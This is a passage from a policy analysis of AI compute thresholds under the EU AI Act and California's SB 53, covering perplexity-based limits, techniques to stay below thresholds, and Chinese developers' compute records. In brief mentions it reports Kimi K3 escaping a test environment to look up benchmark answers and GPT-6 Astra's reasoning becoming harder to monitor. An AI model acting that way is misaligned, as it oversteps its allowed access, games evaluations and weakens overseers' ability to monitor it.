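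OpenAI also leaned towards caution in the tests themselves. A model that refuses a dangerous task might be unable to do it or merely unwilling. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, which makes the model look more dangerous. The model's system card also reports that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and OpenAI released it anyway. Martino Lena objects that companies make dozens of such choices and present them as technical, so a regulator can't easily contest them. The paper proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where a developer has to exercise judgement and explain it.

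### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a new kind of threshold that would measure a model more directly than compute does and leave less to judgement than capability tests do. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would agree on common limits and cross each one only after their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

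To calculate perplexity, a developer takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

loss = −average of ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on its private code, before the later stages of training. The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki places the next important range at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.0.

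Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure. If a developer finds a better algorithm and gets the same model from a tenth of the operations, its compute total falls tenfold but its perplexity stays the same. A commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a reply quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A perplexity limit would therefore cover an efficient model that falls below 10^26 FLOP.

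Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but finds three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results. Kaplan compares OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

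| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Compute thresholds account for such gains slightly better, at least where the law counts compute used in later training.

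Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains that they could adjust training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as able, at almost no cost. Unlike trimming a training run, this would not reduce capability, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the figures across companies, and a company could make its own figure look worse by testing on messier code.

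The third concern is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers possibly more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This would be arbitrage, since developers would comply with the limit but reach the same capability by a riskier method.

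The first objection is the best supported because it rests on published scores, though those scores come from Anthropic's own index. The gaming objection is a prediction, because no limit exists yet to game. It also matters less while the limits remain voluntary, since a company can decline to adopt one it dislikes. It would matter a great deal if a legislature replaced the 10^26 FLOP threshold with a perplexity figure.

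Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Regulatory scrutiny and outside evaluators could make gaming harder, but the evaluators would need freedom to publish what they find, which companies don't always give them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

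## How much capability can be built with training compute below the lines?

A developer that wants a highly capable model without crossing a compute threshold can use a method that needs fewer operations or move some of the work to a stage that the law doesn't count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute several such techniques save. These early figures come from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes, often with models far smaller than today's.

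The EU and California also count compute differently. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says providers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, apart from a list of exclusions. California's SB 53 has only a short definition. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the later changes that count towards the total are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications".

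| Use of compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Research that leads to better algorithms | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model used for distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training a small model and then enlarging it | Both stages counted | Both stages probably counted |
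| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Answering customers' questions | Not counted | Not counted |

### Better algorithms and data

A better architecture or cleaner training text lets a developer get the same result with fewer operations, and neither law adjusts its count of operations for the difference.

Most estimates of this progress are somewhat faster than a doubling every nine months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given result falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers a gain of four- to eightfold a year from two generations of Meta's Llama models, but one of its confidence intervals runs from no gain to tenfold.

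Progress may be much faster for a developer that is catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from the AI safety institute MIRI, measures how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell. The weighted average is about 60-fold a year and the median 16-fold. The weights are subjective, and a reply to the essay's LessWrong version calls the result an overestimate but also calls threefold a year too low.

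The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower ones mostly concern pre-training, while the benchmark scores behind the 60-fold figure also reflect distillation and later training. Dean Ball gave an early example of the combined effect in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Eighteen months after GPT-4 came out with 1.8 trillion parameters, models with 8 billion matched the original on key benchmarks.

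A developer that wants the best capability today can't use next year's algorithms, so this saving is most useful to companies willing to stay behind the frontier.

### Distillation and other forms of reuse

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers many prompts, and the developer trains another model (the student) on the good answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar forms of reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten.

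Their evidence for distillation better supports a lower figure. Several of their examples concern model size, not training compute. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than the language model it learned from. They assume that a model a tenth the size of the one it learns from needs about a tenth of the compute. In the one comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

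The savings measured in reinforcement learning come closer to tenfold. A new agent trained with help from expert agents needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch. In another study, reusing an earlier agent cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match that agent, but only by a factor of two to five when the goal was to surpass it.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes from newer evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold, if the student is to keep a broad set of abilities. Savings on a single test can be much larger. Models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test, and at least a hundred times less on a mathematics test. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of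 its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training.

The student also can't be too small. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

The EU leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which is normally by far the largest part. It does count the operations that generate the answers if the data stay private, but these can be few. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters writes 100 billion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token:

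2 × 10^12 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 2% of the EU's threshold. Discarded answers also count, so a developer that kept one answer in ten would use ten times as much compute for the same amount of data, or 20% of the threshold. A developer that pays to use another company's model as the teacher may not know how large that model is, and could then only guess at the compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled student that falls below. Under SB 53, the student wouldn't need a release report, although training the teacher would still make the company a frontier developer. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) read the EU guidelines as treating a student distilled from a company's own model as part of that model's lifecycle, which would make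 this route much less useful in Europe. They also argue that the student is likely to inherit the teacher's risks, even if its own compute is below the threshold.

### Enlarging a trained model

A developer can train a small model, add new parameters to it, and continue training the larger model. The new parameters have to learn from scratch, but the old ones give the model a head start. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of training compute, depending on the method.

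The top of that range comes from an image model. The same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models, and a different method saved 45% and 22% on two language models of similar size. Around half is therefore a more reasonable guess for language models, though it may not hold for a model thousands of times larger.

The EU guidelines count the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. Under SB 53, enlarging a model is probably a material modification. A developer therefore can't count on staying under a threshold by splitting one large run into two smaller ones and reporting only the second. Enlarging an existing model helps only to the extent that it reduces total training compute.

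### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pistillo and Villalobos worried that developers would stop a training run below 10^26 FLOP, continue training, and call the second part fine-tuning. President Biden's executive order didn't make clear whether the second part would count toward the threshold. SB 53 and the EU guidelines both count it.

They proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute. By their calculation, 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that researchers could reliably detect. But a much smaller amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve a particular skill. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben and colleagues, cites a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Counting such fine-tuning barely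 changes a model's total compute.

Reinforcement learning can take much more compute. The model attempts each problem many times, and generating the attempts may use far more compute than learning from them. In AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11. A developer that counted only the training compute would report less than 1% of the total. The EU guidelines count both, since the generated moves are private training data. SB 53 counts "reinforcement learning" but doesn't define where it begins and ends.

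As the GPT-5 case showed, reinforcement learning can also save compute overall, because it lets developers cut pre-training, perhaps tenfold.

### Spending more compute on each answer

A developer can improve a finished model's performance by letting it reason for longer, or by having it write many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute makes up for training with about 100 times less compute. Performance generally stops improving beyond that point, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute can make up for training with 1,000 to 10,000 times less. Answers in these fields are often easy to check, which helps a system choose among thousands of attempts.

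Most of the figures come from a 2023 study, which predates the first reasoning models, and involve repeated sampling, where a model answers the same question many times. On one mathematics benchmark, taking ten times as many samples improved results as much as using five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute improved results more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

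Erben and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave this compute out of the legal total, because a threshold for developers can't easily account for how customers later use a model. If a developer feeds the model's answers back into training, the EU counts the compute that produced them.

Developers pay for training once but for inference with every question, which discourages heavy use of this technique. However, the cost of inference is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress in inference at about threefold a year, based on the fall in the price of running open-weight models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

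### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants the capability of a model that would normally take 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It has to use a little less than half that compute to get under the American threshold, and less than a twentieth to get under the EU's.

The table applies each technique separately. For distillation, it shows both a fourfold saving (one reading of Epoch's "several-fold") and Pistillo and Villalobos's upper estimate.

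| Technique | Training compute needed | Under 10^26? | Under 10^25? | Compute per answer, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, fourfold saving | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Usually lower |
| Distillation, tenfold saving | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Usually lower |
| Enlargement, 20% saving | 1.6 × 10^26 | No | No | About the same |
| Enlargement, 76% saving | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | About the same |
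| Reasoning methods, tenfold cut in pre-training | About 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Often higher, because answers are longer |
| More inference, twofold saving | Just under 10^26 | Yes | No | 1.4 to 2 times |
| More inference, twentyfold saving | Just under 10^25 | Yes | Yes | 4.5 to 20 times |

Almost any one of the techniques is enough to get under the American threshold. Waiting would also work. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the developer could train an equally capable model with half the compute in about eight months. The row for reasoning methods applies only if the original model didn't use them. Leading developers have used them since late 2024, so a current model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP probably already includes this saving.

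Only heavy use of inference gets the developer under the EU's threshold without waiting. To estimate what that costs, let s be the saving in training compute. If Pistillo and Villalobos's exchange rate holds evenly over the whole range, the smaller model needs between s and s^1.5 times its own usual compute per answer. But its usual compute is lower than the larger model's by about the square root of s, because a developer normally increases a model's size and its training data together. Compared with the larger model, the cost of an answer therefore rises by between

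√s and s

For a twentyfold saving, that is 4.5 to 20 times.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model is used. Pistillo and Villalobos give about 10^11 operations as the usual inference compute for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. If that figure is for one token and scales by the same square-root rule, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 1.4 × 10^15 operations for a 1,000-token answer. The smaller model would need between 5 × 10^15 and 2.7 × 10^16 more operations per answer, which would use up the 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP saved in training after 7 billion to 39 billion answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach that total in one to six weeks, and one that gives 10 million a day would take two to eleven years.

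A small developer, or one that wants a powerful model mainly for its own use, could therefore find this trade attractive. A company with a mass-market chatbot would spend far more on it than it would save by avoiding the duties, which cost it very little.

### Why the savings don't multiply

The savings from these techniques can't simply be multiplied together. On the highest estimates, distillation cuts training compute by a factor of 10, enlargement by 4.2 and extra inference by 100, and a year of better algorithms adds another factor of 3. Multiplying these gives 12,600, which would reduce the 2 × 10^26 FLOP model to about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the training run would cost around $11,000. Hobbyists would be training frontier models if that were possible, and they aren't.

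Multiplying the 60-fold estimate of yearly progress by a further saving from distillation would count the same gain twice, because the estimate comes from finished models, some of them already distilled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models because the teacher model's compute obscures the relationship between training compute and capability.

The gains from these techniques can also overlap. A student model trained on long worked solutions has already learned some of what reinforcement learning would teach it, and a model that reasons well on its first attempt has less to gain from a thousand attempts.

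The numbers also measure different things. Some experiments count parameters, while others count tokens, training steps or total operations, and Epoch notes that it isn't clear how savings in parameters or tokens translate into compute. Some experiments measure performance on a single benchmark, where savings tend to be largest. A developer that wants the full range of a large model's abilities, including its knowledge of obscure facts, should expect smaller savings.

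Compute savings also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested well-known improvements on tiny models and found a combined gain of 7.9 times at about 10^15 FLOP. It extrapolated that at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one of them alone, the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer, would give a gain of 352 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which the same algorithm cuts compute twofold at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandfold at 10^25. The estimates for enlargement rest on small experiments, so they could be wrong in either direction.

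A more modest combination is plausible. A developer that waits a year for a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency and gets a fourfold saving from distillation needs about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Using 1.3 to 1.7 times the original model's compute per answer would then bring it under the EU's threshold. If the two savings overlap enough to halve their combined effect, the developer needs 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and getting under the threshold takes 1.8 to 3.3 times the original compute per answer. Getting under the EU's threshold at this level of capability looks feasible for a developer that is willing to be a year behind, has access to a strong teacher model and accepts somewhat higher running costs.

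### How much discretion do developers have when they count?

The EU guidelines let providers estimate compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A model reported at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have taken almost 1.3 × 10^25. Providers are expected to use their best judgement, so they may not simply pick the lowest plausible figure, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that a provider had done so.

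The compute estimate also depends on the method used. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models, which differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The same model could be estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by one method and 8.6 × 10^24 by the other. They recommended that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, but the guidelines require only one.

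**Synthetic data.** The EU's exclusion for public data gives developers an odd incentive to publish synthetic datasets. A developer that generates a large dataset has to count the compute, including for discarded samples, if it keeps the dataset private, but not if it publishes it. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Erben and colleagues would have excluded most reusable synthetic data, public or private, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

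**Discarded runs.** The EU doesn't count compute used for failed experiments, or for research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. The boundary can be unclear. If a developer trains three versions of a model and releases the best, the other two look like experiments, but if it merges all three, the compute used to train each one counts.

**Merged and reused models.** Erben and colleagues considered a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The total is 10^26 FLOP, but they recommended counting only the largest component, 10^25, because combining models adds less capability than the sum suggests. They acknowledged that developers could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission chose to count the compute behind all the combined weights.

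**Sparse models.** Only a sparse model's active parameters count, and the difference can be large. Take one with a trillion parameters in total and 50 billion active at a time, trained on 20 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

while using all of them would give 1.2 × 10^26. A sparse design is therefore a lawful way to build a very large model under the EU's threshold, and developers have good reasons to use one anyway, since it is also cheaper to run.

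SB 53 doesn't address most of these questions, so a developer near 10^26 FLOP has more room for interpretation than one near the EU's threshold. Using lower-precision numbers would help a developer little under either law, since SB 53 counts integer as well as floating-point operations, and the EU counts every operation equally regardless of precision.

### Leading developers use the same techniques

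Some people doubt that efficiency gains undermine the thresholds, arguing that leading developers use the same techniques and then add more compute. If a better algorithm lets everyone do three times as much with the same chips, a company with ten times its rival's compute keeps that tenfold advantage.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* tests this reply by asking which techniques help companies with little compute more than those with a lot. New algorithms probably don't, because finding them takes many experiments, which need compute, and some of the biggest improvements save more compute at larger scales. Copying other companies' methods helps followers, but leaders can copy too, and a follower that learns a new method on the day of its release still needs months to train a model with it.

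Distillation favours followers, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch thinks distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute by several times but doesn't close it. A follower also needs access to the stronger model, which a leading developer can restrict or withhold. Reasoning across many kinds of task also typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to run itself. Epoch describes its evidence as limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would let a company with less compute catch up.

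The reply is convincing in its claim that developers with the largest training runs will stay ahead. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer would need about two years and nine months to match today's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model with less than 10^25 FLOP. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will by then be about 80 times larger than today's.

But leaders don't always use their savings for larger runs, as Anthropic's 2026 models show. The reply also concerns who is ahead, but a capability can be dangerous regardless of who else has surpassed it. A model that helps someone make a weapon can still do harm when better models exist, although those models may also help others defend against it.

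Whether the EU should raise or lower its threshold depends on which of these matters more. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. A regulator that wanted to cover every model above a fixed level of capability would have to lower it as algorithms improve, and would soon have many more models to supervise. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the figure, but it hadn't committed to doing so.

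## Have smaller developers stayed under the lines, and if so why?

Smaller developers have more reason than the leaders to stay below a threshold, because compliance costs them a larger share of their revenue. The five prominent enough to check are Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax in China. None is known to have used 10^26 FLOP on a model. But Mistral and Z.ai passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and Moonshot probably did in July 2026. DeepSeek's largest model is almost exactly at that threshold, and only MiniMax seems to have stayed below it.

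### The compute record

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish how many parameters their models use per token and, in most cases, the number of training tokens, so anyone can estimate the pre-training compute. The figures for Z.ai and Mistral are estimates Epoch AI made by mid-2025 and cover only older models.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU threshold |
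|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 0.97 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 0.30 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 104 billion | Undisclosed | About 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.4 |
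| GLM-4 (Z.ai) | January 2024 | | | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 |
| GLM-4-Plus (Z.ai) | August 2024 | | | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | | | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | | | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes R1 as close to the frontier models of its day on popular benchmarks, although training V3 had taken only a third of the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek kept using the V3 design for every model until V4, according to the news site The Decoder.

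DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places V4-Pro three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that in April 2026 the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. The technical report's table of contents covers architecture, training and benchmarks in detail but has no section on safety.

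**Moonshot** grew faster. Its K2 model took slightly less compute than DeepSeek V3, based on the size and training data given in InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). K3 came out a year later with more than three times as many active parameters. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates its compute at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that Moonshot trained it on 35 trillion tokens. K3 would be under the EU's threshold only if Moonshot had used fewer than 16 trillion tokens, about as many as for K2, which would be an odd choice for a much larger model.

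Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that at launch the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models tested. In October the company released K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which gives no figure. The total would reach 10^26 only if post-training took about three times as much compute as K3's pre-training, which seems unlikely. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro also passed GPT-6 Astra on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

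Moonshot's safety record is mixed. Its K3 announcement warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, but doesn't report any tests for dangerous abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that in August K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. For K3.1 Pro, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. It measured the effect with an in-house test in which models attack real software vulnerabilities. K3 succeeded on 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro on 81%, and a version trained with the hacking data on 90.5%. Removing the data therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth.

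Z.ai had two models over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. Its recent models use only part of their parameters for each token, so they could fall on either side of the threshold. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the next-best open-weight model when K3 appeared, though well behind it. Open models from MiniMax and Mistral ranked lower. Epoch's mid-2025 list of models over 10^25 FLOP includes nothing from MiniMax.

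Mistral is the most useful test of whether developers avoid the EU's threshold, because it is a European company and can't easily leave the market. Lawmakers agreed on the threshold in December 2023. Mistral released a model slightly above it two months later, and another with nearly twice as much compute five months after that. The duties were still a year away, which weakens the evidence, but Mistral had little prospect of escaping them by leaving Europe. It later signed the EU's code of practice, which commits developers of systemic-risk models to write a safety framework.

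### A model 3% under the threshold

DeepSeek V4-Pro looks more like deliberate avoidance than any other model in the record:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek released the model almost nine months after the EU's duties took effect. A developer that wanted to build the largest model it could without triggering the presumption of systemic risk would aim for roughly this number.

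But the number covers only pre-training, and the EU also counts post-training. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training for the earlier V3.2, according to an unofficial comparison of its reports, also titled *DeepSeek V4*. A similar share would bring V4-Pro to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, and multiplying by six already leaves out some of the computation. A developer carefully staying under the threshold would have left room for post-training.

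DeepSeek's post-training method complicates this. The company trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into one. It is unclear whether the EU's exclusion for teacher models covers teachers that a developer makes from the same base model, though Meyers and colleagues' reading of the guidelines suggests it does not. V4-Pro's legal status could depend on the answer. The technique is poor evidence that DeepSeek was trying to stay under the threshold, since Moonshot used nine teachers in a similar way for K3, whose pre-training alone probably exceeded it.

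A comparable model from another company also makes coincidence more plausible. In June 2026 Meituan, best known for food delivery, announced LongCat 2.0. It has about 48 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, which Cunningham calculates as 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Meituan's model is almost the same size as DeepSeek's but falls just above the EU threshold. A company trying to avoid the threshold would have used slightly less compute. Because the EU accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, either company could probably justify a total on either side.

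### Chips, money and the cost of serving

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 each used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Their developers could have used three times as much without crossing the EU's threshold, so something other than the threshold limited them.

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, gave limited compute as the reason at the World Economic Forum in early 2026: "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute." Fortune (2026), which quotes the remark, attributes the shortage to American export controls. TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking* quotes Moonshot's engineers as saying that for K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, they had pushed their H800s, the less powerful chips Nvidia designed for China, to the limit. These statements deserve some skepticism because companies benefit from presenting themselves as ingenious underdogs.

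Moonshot's choices once it had more compute are better evidence. It used about eight times as much on K3 as on K2 and crossed the EU's threshold. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3's technical report also argues that open-weight developers had neglected pre-training and relied too much on improving models afterwards. A company trying to keep its training compute low would have argued the opposite.

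Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). It usually releases a major model every six months. If it lost all its overseas access, it would expect to take 12 months or more, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has already missed its planned November release. Losing chips wouldn't cause such delays if the companies were deliberately using fewer than they had.

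Money was the tighter limit for MiniMax and Z.ai, at least until they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu found from the listing documents that MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and Z.ai $216 million. OpenAI had spent $5 billion in 2024. Only part of the money went on the final runs that produced released models: 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, or about $32 million and $27 million. Denain and Wu assume that a company pays $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800 and gets 15% to 35% of its peak speed in pre-training. At the middle of both ranges,

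10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2.25 ≈ $25 million

so a single run at the EU's threshold would have taken most of either company's yearly spending on final runs. A run at the American threshold would have cost about $250 million, more than either spent on research compute altogether. Compute may be cheaper than this. But even at the Centre for the Governance of AI's estimate of $70 million, neither could have afforded 10^26 FLOP without more than doubling what it spent on final runs. The Future Society's estimate of about €1 million for compliance is small beside any of these sums.

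The cost of serving customers explains DeepSeek's designs better than Moonshot's. A model with few active parameters is cheaper to train and run, and DeepSeek went further with V4-Pro, which needs 27% as many operations as V3.2 to produce each new token when working through a million tokens of text. Moonshot's K3 uses more than twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro, and Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that Moonshot didn't price K3 as a discount substitute. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3* puts K3's average cost per task at $0.94, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

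No documented case has come to light of a mid-tier developer choosing a model's size or arranging its revenue to escape an AI rule. This absence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a company would have no reason to disclose such a choice. In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions in private, and a transcript leaked. The claims Cunningham examines from it concern chips, training and deployment, and none is about regulation. However, Cunningham doesn't cover the whole transcript, and investors may not have asked about regulation.

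These companies do work around rules that get in their way. American export controls stopped Nvidia from shipping its best chips to China, so Chinese developers rented the same chips in other countries. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told readers after K3's release that this was easy and made part of the restrictions pointless. Renting abroad was generally lawful and gave developers most of what the rule was meant to deny them, so it counts as regulatory arbitrage. Chip smuggling, which Axios also reports, is evasion. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Scruples therefore probably don't explain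 the lack of visible arbitrage around AI safety thresholds. Export controls threatened these developers' ability to train models at all, while the safety thresholds have so far burdened them very little.

### The distillation accusations

American developers have a different explanation for how their Chinese rivals get so much ability from so little compute. By March 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on its answers. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* gives these totals. Denain and Wu attribute over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax alone.

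If each of the sixteen million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion tokens, about 0.25% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Such data can still improve a model considerably, because developers use it after pre-training to teach particular skills.

Several people outside Moonshot doubt that distillation explains K3. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that the model was too good for its performance to be "explained away by distillation or anything like that". His view carries some weight because the distillation explanation would suit OpenAI. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, also said distillation alone could not explain the results. Moonshot's technical report describes all nine of K3's teacher models as Moonshot's own work, but that doesn't settle whether their training data included answers from Claude.

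None of this clears MiniMax, which allegedly collected by far the most. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax spent an unusually large share of its research compute on final runs, as one would expect of a company that copies what works and skips the experiments, but they think three companies are too few for a firm conclusion. They give even less weight to a finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, because the model could have learned that from AI-generated text on the web. Distillation also happens in the other direction. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

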